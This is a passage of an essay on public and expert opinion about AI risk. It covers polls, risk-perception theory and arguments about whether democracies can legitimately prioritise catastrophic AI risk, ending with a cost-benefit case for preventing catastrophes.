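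A study from earlier in the year does show how quickly opinion can move on something concrete. For its report *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania interviewed 1,241 Americans in February–March and again in June–July. Opposition to new data centres in people's own area rose from 49 to 61 per cent. Because most of the same people answered both times, a change in who took part can't explain the 12-point rise. The share who expected AI's impact on the country to be negative went from 42 to 40 per cent, a change well within the margin of error. People apparently turned against local data centres without changing their opinion of AI.

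Salience is harder to track. The poll in which 6 per cent of voters put AI among their top two issues took place three months before the September news, so only repeating the question would show whether AI had moved up by the elections of 3 November. Even a sharp rise might leave it low on the list, as it did in Blue Rose Research's figures. Jain expects a sudden change if a feared harm becomes real. He compares AI with abortion. Polls showed that ending the constitutional right to abortion was unpopular, but they didn't show how badly this would hurt Republicans until the Supreme Court ended that right in 2022. The comparison is reasonable, though the ruling changed the law in many states at once, and an AI incident might affect only one company's servers.

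### An evening at Harvard

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* comes closer to isolating the effect of a warning. It reports surveys of the audience before and after an event at Harvard on 11 March 2026. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke for 13 minutes about why advanced AI could wipe out humanity. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, and the audience asked questions. About half of the audience, 89 people, completed both surveys.

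In the surveys, people estimated the probability that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power, assuming AI companies proceed largely unimpeded. The average estimate rose from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent. Twenty-nine people gave a higher estimate afterwards, six gave a lower one and 54 did not change theirs.

Not much besides the event could have changed anyone's answer in just over an hour. But people who have just listened to a speaker may feel some pressure to agree with him, even in an anonymous survey, and nobody checked whether the shift lasted a week. Soares also co-wrote the study of his talk. The audience was also far from typical. Before the talk, the median attendee put the risk at around 50 per cent, compared with a median of 5 per cent among AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023.

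The more people already knew about the arguments, the less likely they were to raise their estimates after the event. Most newcomers did, compared with 22 per cent of those who had heard a great deal and none of the ten self-described experts, two of whom lowered their estimates. If the wider public reacts the same way, a warning has most of its effect the first time people hear it, and each repetition adds less. That might help explain why concern was no higher in spring 2026 than in 2023.

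The share who agreed that reducing extinction risk from AI should be a global priority rose from 93 to 96 per cent. But as in the Rethink Priorities poll, respondents did not have to rank extinction risk against job loss.

### How a warning grows or fades on its way to the public

In 1988 Roger Kasperson, Ortwin Renn, Paul Slovic and colleagues proposed the *social amplification of risk* framework. It treats news of a hazard as a signal that passes through "stations", such as scientists, journalists, officials, campaigners and friends, each of which can strengthen or weaken it. People react to the signal they receive, and their reactions can cost more than the original damage, for instance when customers stop buying from an entire industry.

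Suppose an AI agent breaks into a company's servers and does little damage. The public may take it as a sign of worse to come if newspapers cover it for weeks and company chiefs call for a slowdown. But if the president calls the fears exaggerated and reporters lose interest, most people may never hear of the same incident.

This description is useful but hard to prove wrong, because we can attribute any rise in concern to somebody amplifying the signal and any fall to somebody weakening it. A proper test would measure the signal separately, for example by counting news reports, and then check whether changes in concern follow.

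YouGov's first two polls of April 2023 happen to provide a rough test of whether a warning raises concern. In the first, people read about the open letter's "profound risks to society and humanity" just before they said how concerned they were about extinction. In the second, YouGov asked about extinction before it mentioned any pause. Each time, 46 per cent were concerned. The reminder evidently made little difference, though many respondents in both polls may already have heard of the letter.

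The framework also implies that it matters who passes on the warning. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 74 per cent of Americans had little or no trust in the heads of AI companies. Yet in the *Politico* poll about half thought that AI leaders who warn of human extinction believe what they say, and only 26 per cent thought such warnings were marketing. People may find a warning more credible when it seems to go against the speaker's own interests.

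### Is there a limit to how much people can worry?

The *finite pool of worry* is the idea that people can only worry so much, so as one worry grows, others shrink. The psychologist Elke Weber applied it to climate change in 2006. If it holds for AI, warnings about extinction would reduce worry about scams and job loss, and an economic crisis would reduce worry about all AI harms.

The COVID-19 pandemic was a good test because it gave everyone a large new worry at once. Darrick Evensen and colleagues surveyed the same 1,858 UK residents in April 2019 and June 2020, and found little sign that concern about climate change had fallen. Respondents considered climate change a bigger threat than COVID-19. Matthew Sisco, Weber and colleagues later found that people paid less attention to climate change during the pandemic, but did not worry about it less.

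The evidence on AI also suggests that concern about one kind of harm does not displace concern about another. In YouGov's polling, concern about extinction and everyday harms rose together in 2025, whereas if people had a finite pool of worry, one would have fallen as the other rose. Hoes and Gilardi's headlines about extinction did not reliably lower concern about immediate harms.

Sisco and colleagues' distinction between worry and attention also helps explain how concern about AI can be widespread while its salience stays low. A person can worry about many things, but a new danger has to compete with other issues for people's attention and for limited news coverage.

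### Liberals and conservatives move apart

WIOD's *Poll* (2023) reports an August 2023 YouGov survey in which similar shares of Democrats (75 per cent) and Republicans (78 per cent) believed AI could someday threaten the existence of the human race.

According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share of liberals concerned that AI would end humanity rose from 42 per cent in 2023 to 61 per cent in September 2026, while the share of conservatives barely changed, from 45 to 44 per cent. Any rise in overall concern since 2023 must therefore have come from liberals and people in the middle.

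These two readings don't show when the change happened, so liberals may have become more worried well before the September warnings. One possible cause is President Trump, who has dismissed existential risk and made AI development a national priority, which gives his opponents a reason to distrust AI development. Another is age, because general concern about AI has risen most among young adults, who tend to be more liberal than their elders. A survey that followed the same people through the 2024 election could have distinguished between these explanations.

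Democrats and Republicans disagree more about how serious the danger is than about whether it exists. In the *Politico* poll, 70 per cent of people who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 saw at least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity, and so did 60 per cent of Trump voters. But in YouGov's survey a few days later, 53 per cent of Democrats and 29 per cent of Republicans called the risks of AI "very serious".

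That difference in intensity matters for a lasting mandate because politicians mostly fear voters who feel strongly. A Republican government could cut AI safety work without losing many votes, even if most of its supporters see some risk. A mandate that depends on one party can also end with an election. Biden signed an executive order on AI safety in October 2023, and Trump revoked it on his first day back in office in January 2025. Laws are harder to undo, but their enforcement and funding still depend on who governs.

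Democrats and Republicans sometimes move in the same direction on AI. In the Annenberg surveys, opposition to local data centres rose between winter and summer 2026 from 57 to 69 per cent among Democrats and from 39 to 54 per cent among Republicans. Voters in both parties can see a data centre and read their own electricity bill, but most know about the danger of losing control of AI only from people they may or may not trust.

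## When experts and the public disagree about risk, whose ranking is better?

Most of what the public hears about losing control of AI comes from experts. But experts disagree about which AI risks matter most, so there is no single expert ranking to measure the public's against. One group of experts puts extinction even further below job loss than the public does.

### No single expert ranking

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 AI experts from 37 countries. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025.

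From a list of 24 risks, each expert chose the three that most concerned them for the next five years. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8 per cent of the experts, followed by the centralisation of power (23.5 per cent) and disinformation (22.1 per cent). If everyone had chosen at random, each risk would have received 12.5 per cent (3 ÷ 24), so the leading risk was chosen only about twice as often as chance would predict, and nearly three-quarters of the experts left it out.

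The experts also estimated how severe each risk in their own field might be. The five most severe risks, which included false information, weapons and dangerous AI capabilities, were rated within 0.05 points of each other on a five-point scale. On average, the experts saw a 21.5 per cent chance that dangerous capabilities would cause a catastrophe by 2030 if companies and governments took no further precautions, and a 12.8 per cent chance that false information would.

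These probabilities are high partly because "catastrophe" meant either more than a million deaths or a financial loss above $100 billion. Saeri and colleagues also acknowledge that experts who volunteer for such a survey may be unusually worried, and that specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do. The experts disagreed most about how likely the catastrophic outcomes were.

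Their list overlaps with the public's. Disinformation is near the top of both, and the experts' leading concern is a form of human misuse, which the public also fears more than AI acting on its own. The experts' top five concerns do not include job loss, the public's most common fear, or AI pursuing its own goals, although "dangerous capabilities" partly covers the latter.

*Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* gives a different picture of the experts. It compares 119 academic AI experts' ratings of 71 statements about AI with those Brauner and colleagues collected from 1,100 Germans. On a scale from −100 to +100, the experts saw less personal risk than the public (19 against 35) and more benefit (15 against −5). The table gives both groups' average likelihood ratings for four of the statements, on the same scale.

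| Outcome within ten years | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Criminals misuse AI | +91 | +68 |
| AI destroys many jobs | +57 | +46 |
| Humans can no longer control AI | −24 | +18 |
| AI destroys humanity | −76 | −20 |

Both groups ranked the outcomes in the same order, but the gap was wider among the experts. They rated the loss of many jobs more than 130 points higher for likelihood than the destruction of humanity, while the public's ratings differed by about 65 points. Anyone who thinks the public underrates extinction must therefore explain why these experts underrate it even more.

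One explanation may be that the survey took place in early 2023, as Petrova (2026) points out in *Experts and the public have radically different visions of an automated future*, and AI has advanced enormously since then. The expert sample is also small for each statement, at about 25 people, because each expert saw only 15 statements. Most of the experts worked in Germany.

Better-known experts disagree just as much. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) notes that the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun assess the danger so differently that at least one camp of leading experts must be fundamentally wrong.

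### The case for correcting the public

The argument over whether experts should correct the public's fears is older than modern AI. In *Breaking the Vicious Circle* (1993), Stephen Breyer, then a federal judge and later a Supreme Court justice, argued that public alarm pushes Congress to pass strict laws that make regulators spend huge sums on tiny risks while larger ones go unaddressed.

Breyer's best-known example is a toxic waste site in New Hampshire. The site was already mostly clean, but a lawsuit continued over whether to spend another $9.3 million on it. The extra work would have let children safely eat small amounts of the soil on 245 days a year instead of 70, but no children played there because the site was a swamp. Breyer proposed a small, politically insulated group of officials who could move money between programmes to save the most lives.

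The legal scholar Cass Sunstein makes a similar diagnosis in *Misfearing* (2006), arguing that people sometimes fear things that pose no significant danger and sometimes neglect serious risks. He attributes both errors to *bounded rationality*, the limits on people's attention and reasoning. This is a powerful argument because such errors lead to deaths. If a million dollars would save ten people from one hazard or one person from another, a government that spends it on the second because voters fear it more lets nine more people die. Because the voters had the facts wrong, they did not choose those extra deaths.

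Suppose a government spends $100 million on labelling deepfakes and nothing on checking whether AI models can help someone make a pathogen, because voters have seen deepfakes but never an engineered plague. If the biologists who worry about pathogens are right, those voters would regret the decision by their own standards.

But Breyer's remedy needs experts who know which risk is bigger. Toxicologists could at least estimate the danger from soil in New Hampshire. On AI, the Delphi experts would tell officials to worry more about catastrophe, while the German academics would tell them to worry less about losing control, so the correction would depend largely on who picked the experts.

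### Consent, fairness and control

Paul Slovic, a founder of the psychometric research on dread, replied that lay people have a richer idea of risk than experts do. Experts often count expected deaths, while lay people also care whether those at risk agreed to it, whether the same people get the benefits, and whether anyone can escape.

Slovic also pointed out that even counting deaths involves a value judgement. Between 1950 and 1970, deaths per ton of coal fell sharply in American mines, but deaths per miner rose slightly. A mine owner and a union leader could each cite a correct figure and reach opposite conclusions about whether mining had become safer, and more data would not settle which figure to use.

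Slovic's point applies to AI. A call-centre worker whose employer replaces her with a chatbot never agreed to the change, and the employer keeps the savings. Her loss would not show up in a count of deaths. The Delphi experts saw the same unfairness on a larger scale. They rated the public as highly or extremely vulnerable to nearly every AI risk, but gave developers and governments most of the responsibility for managing those risks.

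Slovic's complaint fits these experts less well than the engineers he had in mind, because the experts' severity scale included privacy, civil rights and democratic norms. His criteria also don't support the public's ranking, since an AI takeover would be worse than job loss on consent, fairness and control. It would harm billions of people who had no say in building the technology, many of them in countries that had gained little from it, and nobody could opt out. Slovic gives good reasons to respect what the public cares about, but they justify putting job loss first only if one also assumes that takeover is unlikely.

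### Values on both sides

The legal scholar Dan Kahan thought both Sunstein and his opponents had the psychology wrong. In a 2005 blog post, *Secret Ambition of Cass Sunstein*, he called Sunstein's picture of the public the "irrational weigher" model. Its rival is the "rational weigher" model, in which people balance costs and benefits sensibly. Kahan, Slovic and two colleagues proposed a third model, *cultural cognition*, in which people tend to believe whatever facts about a risk fit their idea of a good society. For example, someone who distrusts big companies will believe in a danger that calls for regulation more readily than someone who prizes free enterprise.

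Kahan and Slovic (2006), in *Cultural Evaluations of Risk*, argue that ideas about the good society pervade expert as well as popular judgements of risk, and that a genuine commitment to democracy forbids simply dismissing the public's judgements.

Both halves of this claim are plausible for AI. Democrats are much more likely than Republicans to call its risks very serious, though both have access to the same evidence. Two specialists could agree that extinction has a 1 per cent chance and still rank it differently, because one counts trillions of possible future lives and the other counts only people alive today. Schubert and colleagues found that most of the effective altruists they surveyed thought extinction uniquely bad, while most of the public did not.

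Sunstein replied that cultural cognition is a product of bounded rationality, not an alternative to it. People pick up beliefs from those around them, and those beliefs can be false. This is convincing for factual questions, such as whether a chatbot can guide a novice through making a pathogen, because the answer is the same for Democrats and Republicans. It is much less convincing for how much present people should sacrifice for future ones, since no experiment could show that an answer is false.

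*Fear of Democracy* (Kahan, Slovic and colleagues, 2006) makes one large concession, suggesting that the best defence of Sunstein's programme may be that expert cost-benefit analysis keeps a divisive fight over values out of the law. That defence may work for pesticide limits, where most people want roughly the same thing. It would be difficult to use for extinction, because the weight an analyst gives to future generations can change the result by a factor of a million, and people would notice that value judgement.

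### Reasons for and against the public's order

The public has good reasons to put everyday harms first. Officials can find and compensate victims of fraud. A bank can check whether a new rule has reduced its customers' losses, but nobody can check whether a research programme has lowered the chance of extinction from 2 per cent to 1.9 per cent. Many people also believe that someone who has already lost their savings has a stronger claim to help than someone who might be harmed in 2050.

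Lay people can also reasonably give little weight to experts' forecasts, including the percentages they put on extinction. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* cites research by Recchia, Freeman and Spiegelhalter in which experts predicted the future only slightly better than lay people did. The experts' limited accuracy doesn't make extinction unlikely, however.

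The Delphi experts' estimates weaken the argument from clear remedies. The experts thought cost-effective precautions would cut the chance of a catastrophe from dangerous capabilities from 21.5 to 12 per cent, and from competition between AI developers from 16.6 to 7 per cent. These were among the largest reductions for any risk. Saeri and colleagues caution that higher risks have more room to fall, and they didn't ask the experts which precautions would work.

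A serious weakness of the public's ranking is that experience can't correct it. Someone who underestimates scams may lose money and learn from it, but no one would survive an extinction to learn from it. *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016), a legal study of dangerous experiments, argues that people play down catastrophic risks because they have no experience of them. Politicians then have little reason to act, since they are unlikely to face scrutiny for ignoring an exotic danger.

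Years without a catastrophe are also poor evidence of safety. If a catastrophe had a 1 per cent chance of happening each year, the chance of 30 years without one would still be 74 per cent (0.99³⁰). Most people would find those 30 years reassuring, even though a catastrophe would be more likely than not over any 70-year period.

Scope insensitivity is the other main weakness, and it appears in the German ratings. Participants had to assume that each outcome came true and rate how positive or negative it would be, so likelihood should not have affected their answers. On a scale from −100 to +100, the public rated the destruction of humanity at −43, AI that monitors people's private lives at −51, and criminal misuse at −66. Some people may not have taken the extinction item seriously, but any sensible theory of value counts the death of everyone as worse than surveillance.

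The experts also rated criminal misuse as worse than the destruction of humanity (−92 versus −81). Both scores are near the bottom of the scale and few experts rated each item, so the difference may mean little, but it gives no evidence that expertise corrects the problem.

### Dividing a budget between disasters

People make mistakes even when every item on the list is a catastrophe. In *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks*, Elga, Zhu and Griffiths (2025) asked 2,072 Americans to imagine running an organisation that fights existential risks. Each participant divided $100 million among three unrelated disasters to maximise the chance that none of them happened. Participants saw the current odds of each disaster and how much spending the full budget on it would improve those odds.

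Humanity has to survive every disaster, so the chances of survival multiply. Elga and colleagues illustrate this with two disasters, which can stand here for a plague that humanity has a 4 per cent chance of surviving and an asteroid that it has a 40 per cent chance of surviving. The overall chance is 0.04 × 0.40 = 1.6 per cent. There are two ways to improve it:

Raise survival of the plague from 4 to 9 per cent: 0.09 × 0.40 = 3.6 per cent

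Raise survival of the asteroid from 40 to 80 per cent: 0.04 × 0.80 = 3.2 per cent

Raising the chance of surviving the plague by 5 percentage points is better than raising the chance of surviving the asteroid by 40, because the first gain more than doubles the chance of survival and the second only doubles it.

Now suppose that each of these gains would take the whole $100 million, and that part of the money buys a proportional part of the gain. The best split depends on the ratio of the current survival chance to the gain that the full budget would buy:

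Plague: 4 ÷ 5 = 0.8

Asteroid: 40 ÷ 40 = 1.0

A lower ratio deserves more money. Each disaster gets an equal share of the budget, adjusted by how far its ratio is below or above the average of 0.9:

Plague: 0.5 + (0.9 − 0.8) = 0.6, or $60 million

Asteroid: 0.5 + (0.9 − 1.0) = 0.4, or $40 million

Survival of the plague rises to 7 per cent and survival of the asteroid to 56 per cent, so the overall chance is 0.07 × 0.56 = 3.92 per cent. That is better than spending everything on either one. (If the formula gives a disaster a negative amount, it gets nothing and the others share the budget.)

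Participants tended to spread their money more evenly than the best solution required. They rightly favoured disasters that money could do most about, but they gave too little to the ones humanity was least likely to survive. Describing the options in terms of survival instead of disaster didn't help. Telling participants how many times the full budget would multiply each survival chance didn't help either, and it made more of them fail a comprehension question.

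Their mistake may matter little in practice. In the example, an even split gives 3.90 per cent, almost as good as the optimum. The experiment also often used far worse odds than most people think humanity faces. In an online discussion of the paper, Elga agreed that the effect is modest when each survival chance is above 90 per cent. If the chances are 90 and 99 per cent, raising the lower one by a percentage point is worth only 10 per cent more than raising the higher one by the same amount. Someone who thinks extinction unlikely can fund whatever removes the most risk per dollar.

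The experiment also included no everyday harms, so it can't show that people are wrong to put scams first. Its most useful result for public policy is Elga and colleagues' recommendation to show people complete budgets, each labelled with how much it would reduce the overall risk, instead of asking them to compare programmes one at a time.

### How small a chance can we ignore?

The philosopher Huw Price argues that people can take an AI catastrophe seriously without thinking it likely. *Big bang, low bar* (Price, 2024) defends the rule that the worse a possible failure is, the more improbable it has to be before we can safely ignore it. Price was responding to the 2023 *Nature* editorial that called talk of an AI doomsday a distraction from present risks. He puts the burden of proof on those who want to set the danger aside, because the harm would be so much greater if they were wrong.

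Price uses commercial flying to show how low the acceptable risk from AI that could wipe out humanity should be. Airlines have about one serious accident per 10 million flights, and he treats that rate as a very crude upper limit. A 1-in-10-million chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 800 expected deaths, about as many as in a few airliner crashes, so the limit is less strict than it sounds.

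Economists have reached a similar conclusion by a different method. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) estimates that, even at LeCun's very low estimates of the risk, an ideal planner would give up at least 10 per cent of the world's consumption every year to avoid it. That figure depends on generous assumptions. The model assumes that AI speeds up economic growth to 30 per cent a year, which greatly increases the value of the future being protected, and that the spending eliminates the risk entirely, which no real spending can do.

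Critics reply that this reasoning gives speculation too much weight. If a large enough loss can outweigh any amount of doubt, anyone can demand money by describing a bigger disaster. Philosophers call this *Pascal's mugging*, after an imaginary mugger who has no weapon but promises something so vast that even a tiny chance of it seems worth your wallet. Price answers that the probabilities people claim for an AI disaster are far from tiny. He adds that a lack of statistics is normal in risk management. The engineers who correctly warned against launching the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986 had no large trials to cite either.

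The public's estimates are too unstable to settle the matter. Changing the question's format lowered college graduates' median from 2 per cent to 1 in 30 million, which is below Price's bar. Expert estimates are shaky too, but AI researchers' median for extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power is 5 per cent, and the true risk would still be above the bar if that figure were 100,000 times too high.

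A harder objection is that slowing AI down could also lead to an improbable disaster, for example by delaying a vaccine that would have stopped a terrible pandemic. Price's rule requires us to take that possibility seriously too, but it doesn't determine which danger should take priority.

The rule is also about what deserves attention, and a risk can deserve attention without ranking first. Price wants governments to deal with both present and future risks, so someone could accept his whole argument and still rank scams above extinction. His argument does show that the public would be wrong to want nothing done about extinction, but few people want that.

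Whether catastrophic risk should get more money depends on how much it already gets, because the first researchers on a neglected problem usually achieve more than those who join a crowded one. *The Economics of p(doom)* cites an estimate that the world spent about $50 million on reducing catastrophic AI risk in 2020, compared with billions on making AI more capable. With so little going to prevention, a person could consistently think scams are the more pressing problem and still want the next million dollars to go to preventing a catastrophe. Spending on AI safety has grown a lot since then, so the same person might now want that money to go elsewhere without having changed their ranking.

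## What does democratic legitimacy demand of work the public ranks low?

A critic can grant that AI might one day kill billions and still object that a democratic government has no business putting that danger first when its voters don't. In steps, the objection is:

1. The public gives catastrophic AI risk a low priority.
2. The priorities that count are the ones that present citizens report.
3. A policy that puts a low-priority problem first goes against those priorities.
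4. A policy that goes against the priorities that count lacks democratic legitimacy.
5. Therefore, policy that puts catastrophic AI risk first lacks democratic legitimacy.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject at least one premise. Premise 1 is a fair reading of American polls on extinction and rogue AI, but a doubtful reading of those on AI-assisted weapons or authoritarian control. The other three premises are claims about democracy, and theorists disagree about which of them is wrong.

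The conclusion is also limited to policy that puts catastrophic risk *first*. It doesn't apply to private research, or to a government that spends only a thousandth of its budget on the problem.

### Low priority is not opposition

The theory closest to the objection is that a government is democratic to the extent that it responds to what its citizens want. In *Polyarchy* (1971), the political scientist Robert Dahl called such continuing responsiveness a key characteristic of democracy. Someone who agrees with Dahl may well accept premises 2 and 4 but can question premise 3, because people can rank a problem low and still want the government to do something about it.

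Imagine an electorate of 100 voters and a bill requiring developers to test advanced AI models for dangerous abilities before release. Eighty-six voters favour the bill and 14 oppose it, but only 6 care enough to base their vote on it. The Orange Party supports the bill and the Purple Party opposes it.

All 6 vote Orange. The other 94, including Dana, the imaginary nurse, vote on the cost of living and split 52 to 42 for Purple. Purple wins the election 52 to 48, and the bill dies.

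Even if all 14 opponents of the safeguard voted Purple, at least 38 of Purple's 52 voters, nearly three-quarters, favour it and so disagree with their party. If three of them had voted on the safeguard instead of the cost of living, Orange would have won by 51 to 49. In a referendum, the bill would have passed by 86 to 14.

Purple has won the right to govern, and so to reject the bill, but it can't claim that the voters told it to. If a pollster found AI near the bottom of these voters' concerns, that wouldn't show that they would resent a government that passed the bill. Political scientists call such broad but shallow support a *permissive consensus*, which leaves politicians free to act or to do nothing.

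Shallow support may also disappear when people learn what they would have to give up. Suppose the tests would delay a new cancer drug by a year, and 40 of the 86 supporters change their minds when they hear this. Support falls to 46, and a government that responds to its citizens should drop the bill or change it. The same applies when a government takes money for AI safety from a fixed health budget, because voters would rather have spent every dollar of it on clinics. Premise 3 is therefore false for safeguards that require people to give up little, and closer to true for those that require them to give up a lot. A poll that leaves out what people would give up can't show which kind a proposal is.

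### Good results and fair procedures

Premise 4 makes legitimacy depend entirely on whether a policy matches what people want. The political scientist Fritz Scharpf, writing about the European Union, called this *input legitimacy* and contrasted it with *output legitimacy*, which a government gains by effectively promoting its people's common welfare. Most city residents have no opinion on how much chlorine their tap water should contain, but they accept the waterworks because the water is safe. On this view, AI safety policy could be legitimate because it protects people, whatever they say about their priorities.

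Residents notice when water makes them ill, but nobody can observe an extinction that a safety programme prevented, so its managers could claim success whatever they did. To earn output legitimacy, they would need interim results that outsiders can check, such as whether their tests detect a dangerous ability that other researchers have deliberately trained into a model.

Other theorists locate legitimacy in how a government reaches its decisions. For the philosopher Thomas Christiano, democratic decisions have authority because the procedure publicly treats citizens as equals when they disagree. On this view, Premise 4 is false, because a fair procedure can produce a law that matches nobody's list of priorities. Hardly any voters rank lift inspection among the country's main problems, yet nobody thinks lift-safety laws are illegitimate. If the Orange Party won the next election and passed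 its bill, the law would be legitimate even if most of the party's supporters had again based their vote on prices.

A vote in parliament is only part of a fair procedure. The political scientist Vivien Schmidt added *throughput legitimacy* to Scharpf's input and output legitimacy, meaning the openness, accountability and inclusiveness of what happens between the election and the result. A safety law would do badly by this standard if a few wealthy donors paid for the research, trained the advisers and drafted the text, and everyone else learned of it after the vote.

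Work on catastrophic risk is also harder to do openly, because some of the evidence is dangerous to publish. For example, terrorists could use a detailed account of how a model helped a tester design a pathogen. Officials could instead let independent reviewers or a parliamentary committee examine the evidence in private, but the public would then have to trust those reviewers or the committee.

### What people think after they have discussed it

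Theorists of deliberation see premise 2 as the weak point. The philosopher Jürgen Habermas held that a norm is valid only if everyone it might affect could agree to it in a rational discussion. A ten-second answer to a pollster about a danger the respondent has never discussed falls far short of that standard.

The political scientist James Fishkin developed *deliberative polling* to find out what people would think under better conditions. Researchers survey a random sample of the public, send them balanced briefing material, and bring them together for a weekend of small-group discussions and questions to experts who disagree. They then repeat the survey. In eight such polls for Texas electricity companies in the late 1990s, the average share of customers willing to pay more for renewable energy rose from 52 to 84 per cent.

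Deliberation might also change how people view extinction. In Schubert and colleagues' experiments, a reminder to consider the long-term consequences roughly doubled the share of people who thought extinction uniquely bad, so the original answers were probably not carefully considered. But deliberation may not change people's priorities. When Coleman and colleagues taught people to weigh small probabilities of large disasters, the participants gave preventing extinction about the same priority as an untrained group did.

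Anyone who appeals to the public's considered judgement has to hold the discussion and accept its result, because even a dictator can claim that people *would* agree if they understood. Even then, whoever writes the briefing material can steer the discussion, and after a weekend of deliberation the participants no longer think like the rest of the public, who may see no reason to defer to them.

### Handing over a limited task

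Legislatures often give a specialised body a task that voters rarely think about. The Bank of England has set interest rates since 1997 to meet an inflation target that the elected government chooses. If inflation misses the target by more than one percentage point, the bank's governor must explain why in an open letter. Parliament could end the arrangement with an ordinary law. People who think this kind of delegation is legitimate reject premise 4, at least for the body's individual decisions, because the public's representatives approved the task and can take it back.

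In *Unelected Power* (2018), Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, argues that a legislature should delegate power to an independent agency only when it can state a clear goal and monitor progress towards it. He thinks the legislature should keep major choices about values and about who gains and loses for itself.

The task "keep the risk of extinction from AI low" would fail these conditions. Nobody can measure the risk well enough to tell whether the agency is succeeding, and the agency would have to decide how much economic growth or medical progress to give up for safety. A narrower task comes much closer to meeting the conditions, for example testing every model above a certain size for its ability to help someone make a pathogen and reporting the results. The legislature would still decide what happens to a model that fails the test.

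### People who have no vote

Another way to reject premise 2 is to deny that only present citizens count. The philosopher Robert Goodin argued in 2007 that everyone whose interests a decision might affect should have a say in it, and recognised that this would give almost everyone in the world a vote on almost everything. No country could run on that principle, but it exposes a gap in the objection. If an AI system built in California could cause a disaster in Kenya, a poll of Americans leaves out most of the people at risk. Kenyans might also rank the danger low, but a survey of Americans can't show whether they do.

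Children also have no vote, although they will live longest with whatever adults allow today. In *The Semi-Future Democracy*, Campos (2024) proposes making long-term government legitimate by redesigning voting, representation and public deliberation to include citizens of all ages.

Future generations are harder to include. In *Intergenerational Legitimacy*, Emmelhainz uses environmental problems to argue that political decisions are at least partly illegitimate if they fail to account for their effects on future generations. The political theorist Ludvig Beckman argues against giving future people a democratic claim on us, on the grounds that present governments don't rule over people who will be able to repeal today's laws. His argument is persuasive for a tax or a speed limit, but much less persuasive for an AI catastrophe, which no later parliament can reverse.

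Extinction raises a further puzzle. Someone who suffers from a ruined climate in 2150 can complain that we caused it, but if humanity dies out in 2050, nobody will be alive in 2150 to have been wronged. Goodin's principle therefore gives future people a strong claim when a decision would make their lives worse, for example by leaving them under a dictatorship that nobody can remove, but it is much less clear whether they have a claim to exist at all. A defender of extinction prevention can avoid the puzzle by pointing to the eight billion living people who would die.

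Even if future people count, someone else has to speak for them. Proposals include requiring governments to assess how each major law would affect future generations, holding assemblies of randomly chosen citizens who argue on their behalf, and adding a legislative chamber to represent them. But the people such a chamber represents could never vote its members out.

Mike Gregory and Kritika Maheshwari argue that institutions strong enough to protect the far future would no longer be democratic. Such institutions would have to be permanent, make irreversible decisions, give authority to experts, resist pressure from voters and put future people ahead of present ones. One example is a constitutional rule requiring a 90 per cent majority to change AI safety protocols. In the electorate of 100, this rule would let 11 voters keep a failed protocol in force against the other 89.

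A reader replied to Gregory and Maheshwari's essay that a *longtermist*, someone particularly concerned with humanity's long-term future, might want these features, but that long-term policy can do without them. A safeguard that a simple majority can repeal still protects people while it lasts. The reply is convincing for ordinary safety laws and research budgets. Gregory and Maheshwari are still right about entrenchment. One of their reasons is that they value a future later voters can shape for themselves, which is also a reason to prevent extinction, since extinction would leave no later voters.

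### A case that counts only the living

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes*, Shulman and Thornley argue that standard *cost-benefit analysis*, which compares a policy's cost with the monetary value of its benefits, already justifies far more spending on preventing catastrophes, even if only Americans alive today count.

They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people. For the risks, they rely mainly on the philosopher Toby Ord, who puts the chance over the next century at 10 per cent for an AI disaster, 3 per cent for an engineered pandemic and 5 per cent for a full-scale nuclear war. If the three are independent, the chance of at least one is

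1 − (0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95) ≈ 17 per cent

That risk, spread evenly over the century, is about 1.85 per cent per decade. Such a catastrophe would kill at least five of every nine people, so the average American has about a 1 per cent chance of dying in one within ten years. That is roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

Shulman and Thornley then propose a package of measures, including prototype vaccines, monitoring of wastewater for new pathogens, steps to prevent nuclear war, and research on AI safety. They expect it to cost less than $400 billion over a decade and to lower the chance of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. In other words, if the decade could run 1,000 times, the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one of them. Each American's risk of death would fall by about 0.055 percentage points:

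Lives saved on average: 0.055 per cent × 330 million = 181,500

To put a price on this, they use the *value of a statistical life*, which US agencies estimate from what people will pay to avoid small risks, or how much extra pay they want for dangerous jobs. If 10,000 people would each pay $700 to remove a 1-in-10,000 risk of death, they would together pay $7 million to save one life on average. That is the lowest figure the US Department of Transportation uses. Shulman and Thornley also assume that the whole benefit arrives after ten years and discount it by 7 per cent a year, the highest rate that US regulators apply:

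Value today: 181,500 × $7 million ÷ 1.07¹⁰ ≈ $646 billion

About 80 per cent of the years of life saved would go to Americans who are already alive, so the benefit to them is about $517 billion. This exceeds the package's $400 billion cost, so the package passes the test. Under assumptions that Shulman and Thornley find more realistic, the benefits are more than 20 times the costs.

The 0.1 points are a judgement, and nobody has data to support them. Counting only living Americans, the package has to prevent a catastrophe in about one decade out of 1,300 to break even, which leaves little room for error. If the risks were a tenth as high as Ord thinks and the package removed the same proportion of them, the benefit to living Americans would be about $52 billion and the package would fail the cost-benefit test. It would still pass on the more generous assumptions, so the result depends on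 estimates that experts dispute.

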